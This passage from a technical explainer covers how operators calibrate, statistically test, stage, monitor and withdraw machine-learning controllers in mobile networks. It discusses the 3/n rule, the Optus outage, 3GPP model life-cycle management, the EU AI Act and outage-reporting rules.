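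Splitting data at random puts measurements from the same hours in both the calibration and test sets, which makes the sets similar. In a working network, a controller can be calibrated only on past data. Anyone judging a calibrated controller should therefore check whether the test data was collected after the calibration period.

The misses were moderate, with forecasts too high 37.7% of the time on average. But the method could not meet much stricter limits. In Chicago, its most cautious option produced forecasts that were too high 16.5% of the time, whether the researchers set the limit at 5%, 10% or 15%.

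A fixed margin can also become too cautious. With a simpler calibration method, forecasts at the same three locations were too high only 29.3% of the time, which left capacity unused. On a fourth dataset, where the link was slower in the test month, forecasts were too high 42.3% of the time. Adjusting the margin after each outcome kept the share of forecasts that were too high at the three locations within 1% of the target. This method suits link adaptation, where outcomes arrive in milliseconds, much better than antenna tilt.

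The guarantee also covers only the average over all situations. Even with the random split, forecasts were too high 85% of the time in the tenth of moments with the lowest throughput. Some of these errors were unavoidable, since throughput was often lower than anyone could have predicted. But promising too much throughput also does the most harm at those moments.

In mobile networks, upgrades like the one Yu and colleagues tested can make calibration data out of date. Simeone and colleagues warn that two applications calibrated separately can lose their guarantees when they run together.

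### What a test without failures proves

Testing can support any of these protections, but it takes a surprisingly large number of trials to rule out rare failures. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The rule holds well for more than about 30 trials.

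| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of 1% would then take about 470 trials.

The 300,000 blocks that a busy link sends in five minutes are not independent trials, because neighbouring blocks share nearly the same channel. Similarly, tilt trials run in 300 cells on one day would all share that day's weather and traffic. To rule out a fault like the one in the thousand-cell example, which affects every cell at once on 1% of days, a test has to run for about 300 days. Emergency calls are hard to test because they are rare. If they make up one connection in 100,000, a test needs 30 million connections to include 300 of them.

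Passing a test is also weaker evidence of reliability when engineers choose the best of several controllers. A controller that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If engineers test 20 such controllers, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Simeone and colleagues describe statistical tests that account for the number of candidates. A simple version divides the permitted 5% error probability among the 20 controllers, so each has to pass about 600 trials without a failure.

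### When the protection itself is wrong

A checker can miss an unsafe proposal or block a safe one. Suppose a controller makes 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are unsafe, and the checker blocks 90% of the unsafe ones and 2% of the safe ones. It then blocks 90 unsafe proposals and 198 safe ones, so more than two-thirds of its interventions reduce performance without preventing harm.

Whether caution is worthwhile depends on the service. Sharma and colleagues calculated that cautious forecasts are worthwhile only if an hour of broken service costs more than about four times the value of an hour of sold service. In their analysis, ordinary home broadband falls below this ratio, while business services and those that need very reliable connections exceed it.

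Ten is also an optimistic estimate of how many unsafe proposals the checker would miss, because it is based on a checker that is equally good in all conditions. A controller is most likely to make unsafe proposals in unfamiliar conditions, and a checker trained on similar data is likely to be wrong in the same conditions. A faulty measurement can also cause both to make errors. A simple rule that uses different measurements from the controller's may therefore protect the network better than a more accurate checker that uses the same ones.

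A fallback can itself cause a failure. On 8 November 2023, the Australian operator Optus received changes to its routing information after a routine software upgrade in another network. The changes exceeded preset safety levels on key routers, which disconnected themselves from the core network (iTnews, *Optus attributes outage to bad router data from peer*). The safety levels were the routers' default settings (iTnews, *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*).

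In the Optus outage, a fail-safe disconnected about 90 routers at once. Optus told a Senate inquiry that its team had not been aware of the fail-safe and that none of its reviews had identified the risk, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Risk and resiliency*. At least 2,697 emergency calls failed, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*. The outage involved neither radio settings nor machine learning, but a shield could fail in the same way. Disconnecting one overloaded router may protect it, but disconnecting 90 together leaves customers without service. If every cell has the same shield and one event triggers all of them, the whole network switches to its fallback settings at once, so engineers need to test the fallback across all cells together as well as in a single cell.

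## Releasing, monitoring and withdrawing a controller

An operator does not have to switch on a new controller in every cell at once. It can let the controller do a little more at each step and stop when something goes wrong:

1. Run the model on live data without letting it change any settings.
2. Let it act in a digital twin of the operator's network.
3. Release it to a few cells.
4. Compare a larger group of cells with randomly chosen cells that keep the old rule.
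5. Widen the release in stages.
6. Withdraw the controller if one of the triggers agreed beforehand occurs.

### Running the model without letting it act

In shadow running, the model receives live measurements and records what it would have done, while the old rule keeps control of the radio. This quickly exposes engineering faults such as a missing input, a late answer or a setting outside the permitted range. Engineers also learn how often the model and the rule disagree. If they agree on 95% of blocks, any gain or harm has to start with the other 5%, so engineers can examine those cases first. Shadow running tests a model more fully if it only makes predictions, because a forecast of the SINR five milliseconds ahead can be compared with the measured value whichever rule is in control.

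A shadow log, like any log of the old rule's choices, can rule out some of the model's faster settings but cannot confirm that any of them would have worked. For example, if a block fails at MCS 12, it would almost certainly have failed at the model's choice of 15 too. The log also cannot reveal oscillation, because the model's choices never affect the inputs it receives later.

### Trying it in a digital twin

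The model can act in a digital twin. 3GPP's specification for managing AI includes a stage for this between testing and deployment, which Lin lists as inference emulation. The twin is most useful for events that an operator would never cause on purpose in a live network. Engineers can switch off a cell, simulate a full stadium, delay every measurement by a second, or make all cells fall back at once. They can also test the new controller for conflicts with the applications that will run alongside it after deployment.

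Testing a controller in a digital twin cannot reveal faults that depend on anything the twin leaves out or gets wrong. In the simulation by Almohammedi and colleagues, a 10 dB error in the neighbouring cells' power made a coordinator choose bad settings. Engineers can check a twin by replaying changes the operator has already made, such as last year's tilt adjustments, and comparing the predicted effects with the measured ones. If the predictions are wrong, testing a new tilt controller in that twin provides little evidence of how it will perform. The twin used for the test should also differ from the simulator used for training, or the test will repeat the simulator's mistakes.

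### The first live cells

The first cells to run the controller should vary in terrain, traffic and equipment, and neighbouring cells should be able to take over their users. Running the controller in these cells tests it with real phones and interference and the supplier's actual software, and exposes large faults within hours or days.

Engineers should also test withdrawal by switching the controller off during a busy period and checking that service recovers. In link adaptation, OLLA's last offset for a device may be out of date by then, so restarting from a cautious value is safer. Stopping an antenna tilt controller leaves the antenna at its last setting, so the operator has to restore a saved set of tilts for the whole neighbourhood, not just for one cell.

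Engineers cannot detect a small rise in a rare problem by testing a controller on a few cells. They need to compare enough calls to distinguish the rise from chance.

### How many calls a harm test needs

Suppose the old rule drops 0.5% of calls, and the operator wants to know if the new controller raises this to 0.6%. The number of calls needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

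Here p₁ is 0.005 and p₂ is 0.006. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the controllers are equally good, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Each group therefore needs about 86,000 calls. The control group would have about 430 dropped calls and the other group about 516. The difference of 86 is 2.8 times its typical random variation of about 31.

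This assumes that calls are independent, but calls in one cell share the same terrain, interference and equipment. With m calls per cell, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where ρ measures how alike calls in the same cell are. At a drop rate of 0.5%, ρ = 0.001 means that the cells' true rates differ with a standard deviation of about 0.22 percentage points. With ρ = 0.01, it is about 0.7 points.

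| Calls per cell | Needed per group if ρ = 0.001 | Needed per group if ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94,000 calls in 940 cells | 171,000 calls in 1,700 cells |
| 1,000 | 172,000 calls in 170 cells | 944,000 calls in 940 cells |
| 10,000 | 944,000 calls in 95 cells | 8.7 million calls in 870 cells |

Running the trial for longer soon stops helping, because the test needs a minimum number of cells however many calls each one carries. That minimum is 86 per group with ρ = 0.001 and about 860 with ρ = 0.01. Even with ρ = 0.001, a trial with ten cells per group and 1,000 calls per cell could reliably detect an increase in the drop rate only if the rate nearly doubled, to about 1%.

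Operators can reduce these numbers by comparing each cell with its own past, or by randomly switching a link adaptation controller on and off within each cell. Both methods remove lasting differences between cells from the comparison. Tilt and cell sleep are harder to test because changing them in one cell can push users onto its neighbours, making that cell look better and a neighbouring control cell look worse. The operator then has to randomise whole neighbourhoods of cells, which leaves fewer independent units to compare.

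This test misses a real rise of this size one time in five, so a result of "no significant difference" does not rule out harm, and the operator should report the largest rise consistent with the data. Checking the results five times during the trial and stopping at the first significant one raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%, unless the test corrects for the repeated checks. Harm that affects few users is harder to detect. If it affects only one phone model that makes 3% of calls, collecting 86,000 calls from that model in each group requires about 2.9 million calls per group, before allowing for similarities between calls in the same cell.

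### Widening the release and stating the triggers

Each later stage can cover several times as many cells as the one before. Link adaptation might need a week per stage, to include a weekend, while tilt might need a month or more. Adding cells faster doesn't remove the need to wait, because rare events can trigger faults shared by all the cells running the controller. It makes sense to keep a few per cent of cells on the old rule permanently, both as a comparison and because they keep working if a shared fault stops all the others.

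The operator should write down the triggers for withdrawal before the release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. They might look like this:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The model's output is late, missing or out of range | That cell falls back automatically |
| Prediction errors stay above a threshold for several checks | Fallback in that cell, or for the phone model affected |
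| Released cells drop more calls than control cells, by a stated margin | Stop widening, then withdraw the controller from all released cells |
| An emergency call fails in a released cell | Pause the release until an engineer has found the cause |
| Many cells fall back within minutes of each other | Withdraw the controller everywhere and look for a shared cause |

If the alarm threshold for a single cell gives a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, staff monitoring 1,000 cells will see about ten false alarms a day and may start to ignore alarms. Comparing a cell with nearby control cells removes alarms caused by a storm or a football match.

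### How 3GPP manages a model in use

3GPP calls its version of this process life cycle management. It covers learned functions that the device and base station have to coordinate, such as beam prediction. A learned MCS controller inside the base station needs no such coordination, so the supplier and the operator have to arrange the same protections themselves.

**Identifying the model or function.** The device can report an exact model and version, or only a function it supports, such as beam prediction. According to Huang and colleagues, exact identification suits two-sided models, while reporting only the function takes less signalling. But if the device reports only the function, its maker can replace the model without informing the base station, and monitoring results from before and after the change then come from different models.

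To check that a model's conditions apply, the base station sends the device information about the cell, and the device replies when it has a suitable model available. Ericsson, which proposed this exchange, says a device may have none available because its models were not trained for such a cell, the right one has not been downloaded yet, or the device is short of battery or computing power.

The base station switches the function on, and one or both sides then check its output. For example, the one-bit warning for channel prediction comes only after accuracy has stayed below a threshold for a set number of consecutive checks.

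A device can switch to another of its own models. After a warning, the network can also send a small update (typically a few kilobytes), return to an earlier model, or go back to conventional channel reports. Falling back first is usually safer because an update needs fresh data and time. Retraining was slow on the testbed used by Yu and colleagues, for example.

Existing 5G procedures let the base station deactivate a learned function and return to conventional operation. For 6G, Lin proposes more exact rules for this fallback. For a function that lets the base station send fewer pilots, for example, one low-confidence report or a set number of consecutive medium-confidence reports would trigger fallback. The base station and the device would switch at a specified time, because a device that expects the wrong pilot pattern cannot decode the data properly. Returning to the learned mode would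 require several consecutive high-confidence reports, so that the link does not keep switching back and forth.

### Inputs, predictions and network results

| What engineers monitor | How soon a fault shows | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the range of SINR reports | Seconds to minutes, sometimes before any harm | Familiar inputs that now lead to different results |
| Predictions, compared with what happened | Milliseconds for the MCS, the next full sweep for beams, days for tilt | Harm to other users or cells |
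| Network results, such as dropped calls and throughput | Minutes for a dead cell, days or weeks for a small rise in dropped calls | Which component caused the change |

A simple input check is to count how many new reports have an SINR above a value that 1% of the training data exceeded. Among 10,000 reports, about 100 should exceed it, give or take 10 or so if the reports are independent. If 200 do, conditions have probably changed. The model may still predict well, so unusual inputs are a reason to check its predictions more closely, but not always to switch it off.

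Checking predictions can require extra measurements. 3GPP's metric for beam predictions, as Huang and colleagues describe it, counts how often at least one of the strongest measured beams was among the model's top choices. If the device measures only the beams that the model recommends, it cannot discover a better one that the model missed. An occasional full sweep solves this with few extra measurements. When the model normally needs 16 of 64 beams, sweeping all 64 every hundredth time raises the average number measured from 16 to about 16.5.

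Users notice network results, but other software can keep a fault from showing up in them. For instance, link adaptation can hold the block error rate (BLER) near 10% while a failing beam predictor lowers throughput, so an operator who watches only the BLER would miss the fault.

### Testing updates first, or watching them afterwards

A phone passes its conformance tests before it goes on sale, but its maker may replace its learned models many times after that. RAN4, the 3GPP group that sets performance requirements for devices, has debated how to handle these updates. A draft of 3GPP's *Status Report to TSG* (2025) for the March plenary sets out two options. One is to validate a changed function before the phone activates it, taking the phone's hardware into account. The other is to rely on monitoring and have the network switch the function off if it performs badly.

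Testing first is meant to keep broken models from reaching users. But testing every update on every type of phone could take too much time and effort, and makers might respond by leaving outdated models in place. RAN4 had also not decided whether to test in a laboratory or on the phone itself, or whether a phone could run one model while testing another.

Monitoring tests a model under the conditions users meet, and it costs the phone maker less. But a bad model will affect some users before anyone notices it. 3GPP also lists the harder problem of whether monitoring can isolate one model's performance when the channel, the interference, the scheduler and other AI models vary at the same time. If each phone calculates its own performance figures, they may not be comparable between phones.

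The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, so testing only major changes, as has been suggested, could miss harmful minor ones. The simulated neural receiver that trained on its own output became much less accurate even though nobody had installed a new model.

The draft also mentions a hybrid of the two options, which looks like the best choice. Every update could first go through a short automatic test on recorded channels, which would catch the worst faults. The phone maker could then release it to a small share of phones and monitor them. Lin's proposed conformance tests would make the monitoring more trustworthy. They would place a phone in deliberately unfamiliar conditions and require it to report low confidence or an invalid model within a time limit. They would also limit how often it could wrongly report high confidence to a small share of its reports.

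### Who can switch a model off

The device maker, the network supplier and the operator each control a different part of the system.

| Where the model runs | Who usually updates it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| In the device, with 3GPP signalling | Device maker | The base station can deactivate the function; the device can change models or report that none applies |
| In the device, without signalling | Device maker | Only the device maker, through a software update |
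| In the base station | Network supplier | The operator's management system or the base station, if the supplier has built in a switch |
| In an xApp or rApp | Developer of the application | The operator |
| At both ends | Each company updates its own half | The base station, for the pair; the device can ask it to |

The base station makes the final decision on any change to how it and a device communicate. In Lin's scheme, a device may request fallback but must not on its own change how it processes the signal. If the operator's management system withdraws a model in the base station, the base station stops activating it and uses the conventional method.

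The operator has the least control over models it cannot see. Gao and colleagues describe three levels of cooperation that 3GPP has defined. At the lowest, the device and the network do not coordinate their models. A phone with a learned receiver for ordinary 5G signals is at this level. If an update damages that receiver, the operator cannot restore the old one, but it can group its failure statistics by phone model, using the type code in each phone's identity number, and send the evidence to the maker.

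Even an operator that can switch off the controller may not know when to do so. The supplier understands the model, the phone maker may hold the accuracy data, and the operator receives the complaints. Contracts should therefore state which company monitors which measurements, how fast each must respond, and that the operator's staff can force a fallback at any hour without the supplier's permission.

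### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. One high-risk category covers safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, which can include public mobile networks.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) interpret this narrowly. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure to prevent physical harm to people or property, and a member state must have designated the operator as a critical entity. The operator doesn't have to tell its suppliers about that status, but it can require compliant products in its contracts. The Commission gives AI that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as an example of a safety component,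 and lists AI that optimises a network or predicts its load among the systems outside the category.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, later amended the definition of a safety component and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the regulation's introductory text, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation do not have a safety function. A controller that picks an MCS, a tilt or a sleep schedule to raise speed or save energy is therefore very probably not high-risk.

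The omnibus also postponed the rules for critical infrastructure and the other listed uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026).

Several cases remain unclear:

- **Controllers meant to protect emergency calls.** When a cell fails, a controller might tilt the neighbouring antennas to restore coverage. If its maker sells it as a way to keep emergency calls working, it arguably mitigates a risk to people's safety, as the omnibus describes. But it does not protect the physical integrity of the network, as the draft guidelines require. The draft is also older than the new definition.
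- **Models inside radio equipment.** The European Commission notes that AI outside the infrastructure category may still be high-risk as part of a regulated product, and gives radio equipment as an example. The omnibus adds that being part of such a product does not by itself give a system a safety function, so an ordinary learned receiver probably stays outside.
- **Models that keep changing.** High-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing. A new architecture would probably count as a significant change. Monthly retraining of the same network is much harder to classify.

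The Act classifies a system by its purpose much more than by the consequences of its failure. It would treat an energy-saving controller as an optimisation tool even if a fault in the controller cut someone off from emergency services.

### Reporting an outage

Duties to report outages apply whether or not a controller is high-risk. In the EU, they come from the NIS2 Directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law that also covers accidental failures. An operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the operator, or considerable damage to others. Practical thresholds differ between countries because each member state writes the directive into its own law. The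 final report must give the likely root cause, so a regulator might first learn from it that a learned controller was involved.

In the United States, the FCC's long-standing outage rules require a mobile operator to notify the regulator within two hours of discovering an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes (users multiplied by minutes). If an operator averages 300 users per cell site, 100 sites out of service for half an hour would exactly reach that threshold. Separate triggers cover failures that affect emergency call centres. The operator must file an initial report within three days and a final one within 30 days.

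These rules are less clear about a controller that makes service worse without stopping it. The FCC's definition of an outage includes a significant degradation in users' ability to establish and maintain a connection, so many dropped calls could qualify. But for mobile networks, the FCC calculates the number of affected users from the number of cell sites disabled, and a site that drops one call in 20 is still running. Under NIS2, the operator has to judge whether such a fault is severe enough to report.
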